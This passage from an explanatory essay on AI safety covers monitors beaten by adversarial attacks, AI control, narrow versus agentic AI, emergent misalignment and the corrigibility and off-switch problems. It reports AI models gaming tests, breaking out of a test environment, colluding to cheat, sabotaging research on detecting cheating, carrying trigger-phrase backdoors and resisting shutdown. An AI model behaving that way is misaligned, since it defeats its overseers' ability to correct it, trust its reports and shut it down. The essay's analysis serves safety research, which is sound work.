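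The roles reverse when developers use an AI model to watch another AI for misbehaviour. A monitor whose network stays fixed is in KataGo's position, and the system it watches is in the attacker's. Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be harder to achieve in open-ended settings than in Go, where the attacker can only make legal moves. A system might learn to beat the monitor without having access to it, since the attacker trained only on KataGo also won 6.1 percent of its games against another superhuman program, Leela Zero, and 3.5 percent against a third. A failure rate of a few percent would be serious for a monitor guarding something dangerous.

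But unlike the Go attackers, a confined AI could be penalised for failed attempts. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* quotes a list of handicaps that supporters of AI control (using untrusted AI safely) expect such a system to have. It would have less time to think than the people testing the defences, know less about those defences, and get little chance to practise. If it tried something and failed, its overseers might catch it and make its situation worse. This last handicap depends on the overseers noticing the failures, because a system that could fail unnoticed could practise.

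### Why nobody can predict a pinball

Some obstacles would be the same for any agent, however intelligent. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, an article for the research group AI Impacts, works out an example. Three round disks stand near the top of a pinball table, and the aim is to keep a ball bouncing between them for as long as possible. Heninger simplifies the problem by assuming a flat table with no friction.

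Suppose there are two possible paths for the ball, a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, the ball would hit it at a slightly different angle on each path, and would leave in directions that differ by at least 2d/R, where R is the disk's radius. The next disk is at least a distance L away. By the time the ball gets there, the gap between the two paths has grown to at least

(2L/R) × d

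With a radius of 2 centimetres and a distance of 5 centimetres, each bounce makes the gap at least five times as large. Twelve bounces multiply it by 5¹², or about 244 million. An initial uncertainty the width of an atom becomes 2.4 centimetres, which is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Quantum mechanics rules out preparing the ball with much less initial uncertainty than an atom's width.

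Intelligence helps very little here. A player with instruments a thousand times more precise could predict only about four more bounces, because each extra bounce requires five times the precision.

However, people do get good at pinball. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball with the flippers and send it up ramps whose path they can predict, so it spends little time among the disks. A superintelligence could likewise choose plans that avoid chaotic events, or keep correcting its course, as a thermostat does. This limit on prediction therefore matters most for plans that depend on a long chain of events with no chance to correct course. The overseers would have at least as much trouble predicting where such a chain would lead.

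### How much faster is a smarter agent?

Many of the plans people fear from a superintelligence involve new technology, and inventing technology takes experiments as well as thought. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that this limits how quickly intelligence can turn into power. Archimedes was brilliant, but he could not have discovered relativity without centuries of mathematics and measurements that did not yet exist. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012.

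Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, models an agent that has a pool of ideas to test. A fraction r of the ideas are useful. The agent's intelligence, β, is a number from 0 to 1. With probability β the agent picks a useful idea, and otherwise it picks one at random, which turns out to be useful with probability r. Its chance of picking a useful idea at each step is therefore

π(β) = β + (1 − β) × r

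If every test takes the same time, a smarter agent is faster than a less intelligent one by a factor of

M = π(β of the smarter agent) / π(β of the other agent)

Luuk gives a superintelligent agent a β of 0.9 and an ordinary one 0.1. Suppose one idea in a hundred is useful. The superintelligent agent then picks a useful idea with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.901, and the ordinary agent with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, so the superintelligent agent finds its next useful idea about 8.3 times as quickly. If half the ideas are useful, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.55, and it finds one only 1.7 times as quickly. As useful ideas become rarer, the ratio approaches 0.9/0.1 = 9 but never exceeds it.

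The smarter agent's advantage is therefore largest on problems where good ideas are hard to find. But these problems often take everyone a long time, because solving them requires running experiments.

Luuk then simulated agents working through a hundred possible discoveries, some of which they could test only after making others. Each possible discovery came with nine useless ideas. A test took one unit of time in the digital scenarios and a hundred in the physical ones. Luuk also ran versions in which ten important steps required authorisation. Each of those steps took 20 times as long as a normal test in the digital case and 5 times as long in the physical one. The table gives the average time each agent needed to make all the discoveries it could.

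| Scenario | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, with authorisation | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with authorisation | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

In the digital scenario, authorisation cut the superintelligent agent's advantage over the ordinary agent from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The superintelligent agent took almost five times as long as before, while the ordinary agent took 1.6 times as long. Luuk explains that the superintelligent agent wastes very little time on bad ideas, so compulsory waiting accounts for most of its total time.

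In absolute terms, though, authorisation slowed the superintelligent agent by about 41 units of time and the ordinary agent by about 56. Even with authorisation, the superintelligent agent took 51.5 units, while the ordinary agent took 90.3 without it. The delays would give overseers more time to notice a problem, but they would not slow a superintelligence to the speed of an ordinary agent.

### What the model assumes

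These results depend heavily on a few assumptions. Luuk describes the fixed time per test as the strongest of them. A superintelligence might invent a better instrument, or an experiment that tests many ideas at once, which would make every later test quicker. Luuk replies that the invention would also need testing, but accepts that the model leaves out the resulting speed-up.

The advantage has a ceiling because Luuk treats intelligence as a single number, β, that cannot exceed 1. If an ordinary agent has a β of 0.1, a perfect one can be at most ten times as fast, whatever the problem. This limit follows from the numbers Luuk chose, and nobody has measured β for a person. When the weaker agent picked almost entirely at random, the superintelligent one was 77 times as fast in the digital scenario without authorisation.

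In the model, both agents also choose from the same pool of ideas and differ only in how well they choose. But nobody in the eleventh century would have listed the air conditioner as a way to cool a house. If a superintelligence's main advantage is thinking of things people never would, the model leaves out most of that advantage.

In the simulations, authorisation always takes a fixed time and the agent always gets it in the end. A real official could refuse, which would make the barrier stronger than in the model. But the agent might also deceive the official or find a way to act without permission, and the model doesn't allow for that. Luuk accepts that restrictions of this kind would be useless if every complicated system had a flaw through which a superintelligence could gain control. But Luuk replies that the agent would still have to find the flaw, get the access needed to exploit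 it, and act before anyone responded. Whether it could do this depends on the particular system. KataGo's flaw went unexploited for years while enthusiasts and professionals used the program, until researchers trained an attacker to look for it.

Luuk also concedes that the argument from slow experiments is weakest for purely digital plans, such as breaking into computer networks, because an agent can try thousands of ideas quickly. Luuk therefore wants important digital actions to wait for something outside the computer, such as a physical key or a second person's approval.

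Finally, Luuk assumes that the agent will misuse whatever power it gains. The simulations estimate how long a hostile superintelligence would take to become dangerous, but they provide no evidence about whether a system that is superhuman at its task would be hostile.

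## Can a system be superhuman at its task and still have narrow goals?

Chess engines have played better than any person for about two decades, and they still only play chess. Stafford notes in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that even a phone app can now play at grandmaster level. Nobody worries that the app will stop its owner from closing it. If a system can be this good at a task without pursuing anything else, people might be able to benefit from a superhuman system without creating one that works against them.

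### Ability, goals and reach

A system can be narrow in its abilities, its goals or its reach (the part of the world its outputs can affect). Stockfish is narrow in all three.

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, is almost as narrow as a chess engine but far more useful. Proteins are chains of smaller molecules that fold into complicated shapes. AlphaFold takes the sequence of a chain and estimates where each atom will end up. No person can do this by reading the sequence, and measuring a single structure in a laboratory can take months or years. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. Biologists use AlphaFold's predictions to design drugs, but people decide what to do with each prediction.

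Software with narrow abilities can still do a lot of damage if it has enough reach. In 2012, a faulty trading program at the firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour. The program had no plan to harm anyone, and a person could have stopped it by disconnecting it, but nobody did in time.

A goal can also have a narrow subject but set no limit on the resources used to pursue it. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, pointed out in about 1990 that a machine with the goal of playing the best possible chess could turn all the resources it could get into chess-playing hardware. Stockfish can't do this, but a system that could consider a wider range of actions would need a bounded goal, one that limits the time and resources it can use and the side effects it can cause.

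### Would a system smart enough to take over question its goal?

Müller and Cannon argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) that the usual case for AI risk depends on two different kinds of intelligence. General intelligence is the broad ability that people have, and a superintelligence would have more of it. Instrumental intelligence is skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. They accept that a system with enough general intelligence would escape human control, but they accept the orthogonality thesis only for instrumental intelligence.

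1. A system that only looks for ways to reach a given goal works within a frame, which is a fixed picture of what is relevant. A Go program considers Go moves.
2. To threaten humanity, the program would have to step outside that frame. It might notice, for example, that it can't win if somebody turns it off.
3. A system that can step outside its frame can think about anything a person can, including whether winning at Go is worth the harm it would do.
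4. So there is no good reason to assume that it would never revise its goal.

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program called AlphaGo+++. In the usual story, it can work out that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning, but it never thinks that "some things are more important than me winning at Go". They think it is arbitrary to suppose that the program could have the first thought but not the second.

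The mathematician Olle Häggström replied that the program could have all of these thoughts and still keep its goal. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he imagines a system that maximises paperclips and considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips, and by that standard keeping its present goal is nearly always better.

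He adds that greater intelligence helps a system reject false statements as well as find true ones. A smarter system is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "more Go victories" to the Go program, then the claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal, is false by the program's standard.

Häggström allows for exceptions. A stronger AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promise to maintain a huge heap of paperclips if it does. The maximiser would then give up its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

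This reply works for a system whose choices all come from one fixed scoring rule, like the enchanted broom that keeps filling the cauldron. It is less informative about whether real systems would be like that. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why the paperclip maximiser couldn't rise above its goal, Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been simply to maximise paperclips. That answer makes the point true by definition, so developers would still have to find out by experiment what kind of goal a system has, if it has one at all.

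Even if Müller and Cannon are right, a system that rethinks its goals might not be any easier to constrain. It could replace the goal its makers gave it with one they like even less. Müller and Cannon say there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligent being might accept them, although they don't endorse that conclusion.

Their second step is more useful to engineers. A system that never steps outside its frame will not plan a takeover, however good it is at its task. Engineers would need to find out whether they can keep a system inside its frame and still make it useful for many kinds of work.

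### Drexler's model of AI services

Eric Drexler, whose ideas about confining superhuman machines Vinge had rejected in 1993, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could get superhuman help with almost any task from a large collection of AI services, without building a single agent that could do everything. He called this model comprehensive AI services.

A service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a part for a spacecraft. It receives an input, uses a limited amount of time and computing power, and returns a result. Drexler's main example is translation. A translator with broad knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry would produce better translations, but its goal could stay narrow, since its job would still end when it had translated the text.

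The collection becomes general because it includes services that develop new services. If a customer needs something that no existing service can do, development services work out what is wanted, then build, test and later upgrade a system that does it. A translation service, for example, doesn't need to know how to build translation services. AI could therefore speed up AI research without any system rewriting itself, and engineers could test each finished service before releasing it.

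Drexler also uses the orthogonality thesis against the usual argument for AI risk. If any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, it can be combined with the goal of translating one sentence. Staying in operation and gathering resources help an agent that has long-term plans, but would be wasted effort for a task that ends in a few seconds.

He thinks that stronger optimisation can therefore make a system safer. A racing car is so specialised for speed that it can't carry a busload of passengers. Similarly, if developers select services for low cost as well as quality, a better-optimised service will spend less effort on anything outside its task. Even the broom would stop fetching water if each bucket carried a penalty greater than the 0.0009 it added to the expected score.

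Drexler's claim covers objectives that penalize a system for the resources it uses and for its side effects, so it depends on developers including the right penalties. If a developer leaves out an important side effect, the system has no reason to avoid it.

Drexler thought the same services would also make it easier to build a dangerous general agent, and he expected somebody to build one unless others prevented it. He wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He hoped that people would by then have superhuman services to help them deal with such an agent.

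Drexler returned to his model of AI services in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He still thought his model fitted well, because developers could adapt a general system to a focused role through training and prompts. But he conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and noted that a language model could play the part of a system planning world conquest if prompted to.

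A system built only to translate can't do anything else, whereas a general model told to translate still has all its other abilities.

### Systems that only give advice

Another way to limit a general system is to let it recommend actions but not take them. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). His argument, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, compares a tool with an agent. Both use the data they have to calculate which action would do best on some measure. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool explains its calculation to the user.

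Google Maps is a tool in this sense. A driver who doesn't like the route it suggests can ask for another. The program doesn't score a route higher if the driver accepts it, so tricking the driver wouldn't raise the route's score. Karnofsky thought a general AI could work the same way, and that it might help people work out how to make agents safe.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues made a more detailed proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have two parts. One would generate theories that might explain the data and estimate how likely each is to be true. The other would use these theories to answer questions, taking into account the uncertainty about which are true. The system would have no goals to pursue in the world.

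Ordinary language models learn to continue text as a person might, so they can pick up human habits such as flattery and deception. A Scientist AI would instead try to explain why somebody wrote the text. For example, a company's website might call its product safe because it is safe, or because the company wants to sell it. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the system as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and the guardrail would block the action if the estimate was too high.

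Advice can still be dangerous if people follow it without understanding it. One commenter on Karnofsky's argument imagined a user asking a tool for peace on earth. The tool tells the user to press Enter, and two years later no people are left. Karnofsky's tool is supposed to explain the likely effects of each plan, which would help if the user could follow the explanation. But the plan might depend on science that nobody knows, as a sketch of an air conditioner would have in the eleventh century.

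People might also choose to turn the tool into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* gives a reason why the tool itself might recommend this. Suppose someone asks the tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have. Those resources include the tool, which may be more capable than anything else they own, so the best plan could be to let it carry out the work. The tool wouldn't need to deceive anyone to recommend this, since the advice might be correct.

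In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen makes the fullest case against relying on tool AIs. The first argument is that agents are worth more money because people usually want a result more than advice. For example, they would rather be driven somewhere than get good directions.

People also slow the process down, and the faster the AI gets, the more its owners gain by leaving people out. Suppose an AI takes nine hours to prepare a decision and a person takes one hour to check it. Skipping the check would save only a tenth of the time. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, it finishes its part in about five minutes, but the person still takes an hour. Skipping the check would then make the whole process about twelve times as fast.

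Eventually the person may add errors instead of catching them. In "advanced chess", each team combines people with chess engines. At first, the people helped a great deal by choosing among the engines' suggestions. According to Gwern, from around 2007 teams increasingly won because the people on the other team made mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. But in chess everybody agrees on what counts as winning. A person who reviews an AI's business plan may be there to notice that it is pursuing the wrong goal, and we can't learn much from chess about how useful that is.

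Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system can learn faster if it chooses which examples to study, which experiments to run and how long to think about each question. An agent can also do anything a tool does by only answering questions. So the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough experience to learn when acting helps.

This is a good argument for giving systems more choices, but it uses a very broad notion of agency. Gwern counts a neural network as taking actions when it picks which parts of an image to examine closely. Choices like these end with the computation and give the network no reason to resist shutdown. A system can therefore gain much of the advantage Gwern describes without a long-term goal. The economic argument is harder to answer, because customers may want an agent that keeps working towards a distant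 result.

### How much work needs a long view?

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman think people should limit how far ahead a system plans, but they don't mind if it acts. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, they define a short-term goal as one whose result people can judge on its own merits. Designing a bridge, writing a piece of software and driving a car all count, but running a company for ten years does not, because nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until the company has followed it.

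They expect systems with short-term goals to do most of the valuable work. They argue that people would lose control only if a powerful AI with long-term goals could beat people who have the help of powerful AI with short-term goals. They picture a contest between two companies that both have AI engineers, one led by a human chief executive with AI advisers and the other by an AI chief executive.

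Barak and Edelman doubt that the AI chief executive would have much advantage. Better models and faster computers have greatly improved weather forecasts for the next few days, but have helped much less with forecasts several weeks ahead. They think the same is true of business and politics, because small surprises add up and other people react in unexpected ways. Beyond a certain time horizon, a very clever planner does no better than somebody using a simple rule.

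They support this with figures from the Swedish army's entrance tests. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for doctors, yet they earned about three times as much as the doctors. If running a large company rewarded intelligence as strongly as medicine does, one might expect the executives to have the higher scores. But all these men fall within the ordinary human range, so the comparison is weak evidence about a system far outside it.

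It is also hard to train systems to plan far ahead. Suppose an AI gets a reward only at the end of a series of steps, and each step has a 5 percent chance of leading to a dead end. The chance of reaching the reward is about 60 percent (0.95^10) for ten steps, but only about 0.6 percent for a hundred. With so few successes at the longer task, the AI would have little to learn from.

Finally, Barak and Edelman argue that training for short tasks should not normally produce long-term goals. Suppose developers train an AI programmer to write code that passes a set of tests, and it later gets to write the tests too. It could raise its total score by writing a faulty test, which would earn a low score itself but let it score highly on everything the test checks. They think it wouldn't do this, because its training rewarded each task separately.

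Much of this evidence dates from when GPT-3 was one of the leading language models and training by trial and error had worked mainly in games. Developers have since used that method widely to train language models on mathematics and programming. Agents can now complete day-long software tasks, though a corporate strategy takes years to carry out. But the OpenAI agents that looked for better internet access because it might be useful to the group were already pursuing something beyond their own immediate tasks.

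One commenter on the essay disagreed that scientists and engineers work only towards short-term goals. The mathematician Richard Hamilton had a long-term plan for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, and the plan's value was not obvious until Grigori Perelman completed the proof. Another commenter pointed out that an AI needs only one long-range plan that works, while people would have to be safe against all of them.

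Unpredictability also matters less to a planner that can adapt. An AI with a distant goal could plan only a few steps ahead, gathering money and information that would help in many possible futures. Barak and Edelman's argument is strongest against a brilliant scheme that depends on everything going as expected, and an AI might not need such a scheme.

### What people buy, and what happens when services combine

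An earlier Effective Altruism Forum post, *can we evaluate the tool versus agent agi prediction*, judged that both sides had been fairly wrong. Language models were much more general than supporters of tool AI had expected, but also "extremely non-agentic". That description no longer fits the leading products. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026. According to Fortune, the company opened them in December to subscribers paying $20 a month, and they can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects, without being asked each time.

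*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives two reasons to expect AI agents. Companies build them because customers want them, and training a system to solve harder problems tends to make it act more like an agent anyway. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests.

Gwern seems to have been right about what people would buy, but the sale of these products doesn't show what kind of goals the agents have. A personal agent that books a flight can stop when it has the ticket, and Drexler's model includes such task-focused agents. The risk is greater if the owner asks the agent to keep making as much money as possible. In 2019 Drexler warned about giving a system that objective and full access to the internet. It might bet that a company's shares will fall and then spread false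 news about it, or crash a power grid.

Services that are safe on their own could also become dangerous together. Drexler accepted that combinations of services might develop "agent-like behaviors" that nobody intended, and called for more research on how to avoid this, but he rejected the idea that it was bound to happen. Services that compete with and criticise one another need not share a goal, any more than the companies in an economy do.

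He said AI systems can collude against their users more easily when they are few and similar, when they interact repeatedly and can see what the others do, and when they can succeed without all joining in. Designers can make collusion harder by using many different systems, giving each only the information it needs, and wiping their memories between tasks. They can also add critics, any one of which could expose a deceptive answer.

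The OpenAI agents that coordinated their cheating met most of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion. They could read from and write to the same cache, and a cheat could work without every agent's help. But there were more than 1,200 of them, so large numbers alone are not much protection against collusion. Vaid's experiments, in which agents copied a teammate's cheat even after a reviewer had rejected it, suggest that a critic has to do more than reject bad work and may need to keep other agents from seeing it.

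Both cases show that testing services one at a time is not enough, though neither shows that a group of agents will form a single agent with a lasting goal. Designers who follow Drexler's advice also give up some convenience, because people want a personal assistant to remember their preferences and share information with other programs.

### Does narrow training produce narrow goals?

Developers who turn a general model into a specialist by training it on one kind of task can make it behave badly on other tasks, as Betley, Tan and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code, and the assistant provides code with a security flaw and doesn't mention it.

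The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of open-ended questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice to users who said they were bored. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had chosen in advance, the trained model gave such answers about 6 percent of the time.

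In another version, the users explained that they needed insecure code for a class on computer security. The assistant gave the same code, but the resulting model did not become hostile, so the flawed code alone was not the cause. Training apparently taught the first model something broader than how to write bad code, such as how to be the kind of assistant that secretly harms its users.

Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. The model gave hostile answers when the phrase was present and seemed normal otherwise. A tester who didn't know the phrase could easily have concluded that nothing was wrong.

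Other researchers found the same effect with different training data. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes models that became broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Some gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time. Anthropic found a related effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). In 12 percent of test runs, a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also tried to sabotage research on detecting such cheating. The broader misalignment mostly disappeared when the researchers told the model during training that the cheating was acceptable, much as the security class had made a difference to Betley's models.

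The damage can be easy to repair. OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. But developers will do this only if they notice the problem.

*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025) helps explain why the bad habit spreads. The researchers trained a model to give bad medical advice while behaving normally on other subjects, but they had to add a penalty for changing its answers on those subjects. Without the penalty, the model learned to misbehave generally, which took a smaller change to the model and was more stable.

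These results fit Drexler's argument surprisingly well. He expected optimisation to keep a system focused if its objective penalised effects outside the task. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, and the new behaviour spread. When the researchers added one, the behaviour stayed narrow. However, the penalty covered changes only on the kinds of question they included, so a model could still change in situations they didn't think of.

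These experiments show that narrow training data is poor evidence that the result will be narrow, at least when the model already knows a great deal about human behaviour. AlphaFold, by contrast, learned from protein data and never learned to hold a conversation, so it has no general character that bad examples could change. The experiments don't show that the models had acquired a lasting goal of harming people, since they mostly measured what models said, and most of the answers were still normal.

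### When narrowness holds, and what it costs

AlphaFold loses almost nothing by being narrow. Biologists want a protein's structure, and the program can predict one without information about how they will use it. Its makers can also confirm from its design that it is narrow, since it has no means of sending an email or continuing to work after it has answered. When a general model is instructed to do one task, its makers have to rely on its behavior to judge whether it is narrow.

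Makers can make a model safer by limiting its access to tools and its working time, and by erasing its memory after each job. Even a model with a bad goal would then have difficulty carrying out a long plan. But its answers could still do harm if people acted on them, and the model would be worse at any job that requires it to learn from experience. Similarly, keeping a service fixed between upgrades avoids having to certify a system that keeps changing, but the service can't improve while it works.

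Narrow goals are the greatest disadvantage in long projects with no clear stopping point, such as running a company or directing a research programme. People could divide the work into bounded tasks, but someone has to choose the tasks and notice when the overall plan has stopped making sense. People slow the project down if they do this themselves, and an AI that does it needs a broad view of the project and a goal that covers results months later. Drexler thinks that planning and coordination can be bounded services too, with people making the strategic decisions. Nobody has yet shown that this arrangement could match a single superhuman agent on a project lasting years.

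Competition makes this drawback matter more, because a company that keeps its systems narrow may lose customers to one that doesn't. Karnofsky answered that security measures should stop people from launching unsafe agents, and some later proposals would permit only narrow AI. Without such rules, a developer who wants to sell a general agent needs a way to give it a goal that stays bounded even when it has broad abilities and wide reach.

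## Can limits be built into the goal itself?

The enchanted broom would stop Mickey from switching it off, because its score depends only on whether the cauldron is full. An obvious fix is to also give the broom credit for shutting down when somebody presses a button. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) explains why this is harder than it sounds.

A system is corrigible if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it. It lets them alter it or turn it off, and doesn't deceive or manipulate them. It repairs its safety devices when they break, or at least reports the fault, and any new system it builds is corrigible too.

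Soares and colleagues want a system with no motive to resist, because a system with that motive may find a way to act on it. If a toaster is going to burn the bread, they write, its designer shouldn't add a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. A penalty for deception has the same fault, because it gives the system a reason to look for the nearest unblocked strategy, a way of misleading people that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover.

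### The reward for shutting down

Suppose the broom expects to score 1 if nobody presses the button, and gets 0.5 for shutting down if Mickey presses it. It thinks there is a 40 percent chance that he will. If it leaves the button alone, its expected score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If it can hide the button and lose only 0.05 points by doing so, its expected score is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, so it hides the button.

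If the reward for shutting down rises to 2, leaving the button alone is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, but frightening Mickey into pressing it is worth 2. Soares and colleagues prove that this problem is general: the system will give up something it values to prevent a shutdown if the reward is too low, or to cause one if the reward is too high. A system that couldn't reach its own button might deliberately do harm so that its operators would press it.

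A reward of exactly 1 would remove both motives, but only until the broom's prospects changed. A system that won the lottery, for example, would have more to lose from a shutdown. Armstrong therefore proposed continually adjusting the reward to match the score the system expects without a shutdown. The system is then indifferent to the button and won't sacrifice any of its score to change whether anyone presses it.

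Unfortunately, the AI also won't sacrifice anything to keep the button working. If it writes software to run heavy machinery, and including a shutdown command would take slightly longer, it will leave the command out. Soares adds that it would approve an update that deleted the button's code as useless.

More strangely, indifference can also make the system act as though pressing the button after bad luck could prevent the bad luck. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the system if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The system could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Because of the correction, the system values each plan by what it would score in the cases where the button stays unpressed. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the system values this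 plan at 10 and builds the arm.

Soares and colleagues concluded that the shutdown problem was wide open. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) defends the opposite approach of making shutdown the system's goal. If such a system worked out how to escape control, it would shut itself down, and its makers would learn how capable it had become. The paper also argues that the system's motive to manipulate people into pressing the shutdown button is a less serious problem than Soares and colleagues thought.

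### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that aims to do what is best for a particular person, rather than to maximize a fixed score. The robot is unsure what is best for that person, and it treats their use of the off switch as evidence.

The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is U. It can act at once and bypass the switch, which is worth U. It can shut itself down, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

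Suppose the robot thinks U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, while the person knows which it is. The robot's choices then have these expected values:

- Act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Shut down: 0
- Wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does best by waiting, because the person will veto the action in exactly the cases where it would do harm. Its incentive to leave the switch alone is 6 − 2 = 4. In general, the incentive is

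Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The robot has no motive to provoke a shutdown either, which is an improvement on the rewards for the broom.

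But people make mistakes. Suppose the person makes the right decision with probability c. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × c × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − c) × 10, which simplifies to 10c − 4. This is more than 2 only if c is above 0.6, so the robot would bypass a person who was right half the time.

The incentive also weakens as the robot becomes surer of itself. If it is 99 percent sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.8 and waiting for a perfect judge is worth 9.9. Waiting for an imperfect judge is worthwhile only if the judge is right more than 99 percent of the time, so in this example the robot defers only to somebody it considers more reliable than itself.

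That rule makes sense in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, because the toddler shouldn't be able to switch the car off. It is much less reassuring for a superintelligence, which could reasonably consider itself a better judge than its makers on almost every subject. It might be just as confident if it were wrong about what they want.

Designers could make the robot less sure of itself than the evidence warrants, but it would then choose worse actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a related result by Smitha Milli and others, who found that when people give imperfect orders, a robot trying to help them can serve them better by acting on what it infers they want than by obeying literally.

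A robot can also be unsure about the wrong thing. Soares and colleagues imagine a system that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction and doesn't know what produces it. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better. But it would still resist a shutdown meant to stop it drugging people, because it has no doubts about the goal itself, which is what its makers got wrong.

The game assumes that the switch is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then make the decision itself. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an agent might not value learning at all, or might not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, where the AI and the person each know things the other doesn't,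 the AI sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the AI defer less. An overseer would find it hard to tell an AI that avoids shutdown in order to help from one that is dangerous.

### An agent with no view on how long it runs

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed an agent that has preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. If it makes paperclips, it prefers making 20 before a Tuesday shutdown to making 10, but it has no preference between a Tuesday shutdown and a Friday one, however many paperclips each allows. *The Veto Variable* notes that this design doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about its objective.

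Economists call such preferences incomplete, and they differ from indifference. Someone indifferent between two holidays will choose whichever becomes a pound cheaper, but someone who can't rank a career in law against one in music usually still can't after the law firm offers another pound. Similarly, the prospect of extra paperclips on Friday doesn't make Thornley's agent prefer to survive until then, so it won't give up any paperclips to delay its shutdown.

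Thornley also expects this pattern to be easier to train than an aversion to resisting shutdown. Whether an action counts as resistance depends on complicated human judgements. An agent that avoids an early shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, but one that avoids it by doing good work is not. Trainers can check a pattern of choices between short and long runs without making those judgements.

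If the agent builds a helper that ignores the off switch, it also has no reason to spend resources on hiding this, so people would have a better chance of noticing. But the design deals only with shutdown. An agent could be entirely neutral about when it is shut down and still remove a person who stood where it wanted to build a factory.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the two approaches in a version of the off-switch game where the robot can block or cause its own shutdown. One requirement is that the robot's preferences about its task and its preferences about shutdown should not depend on each other.

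### Settling for a good action instead of the best one

The broom goes to extremes because it looks for the highest score available. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed an alternative called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts with a set of ordinary actions, weighted by how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks them by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, using the same weights.

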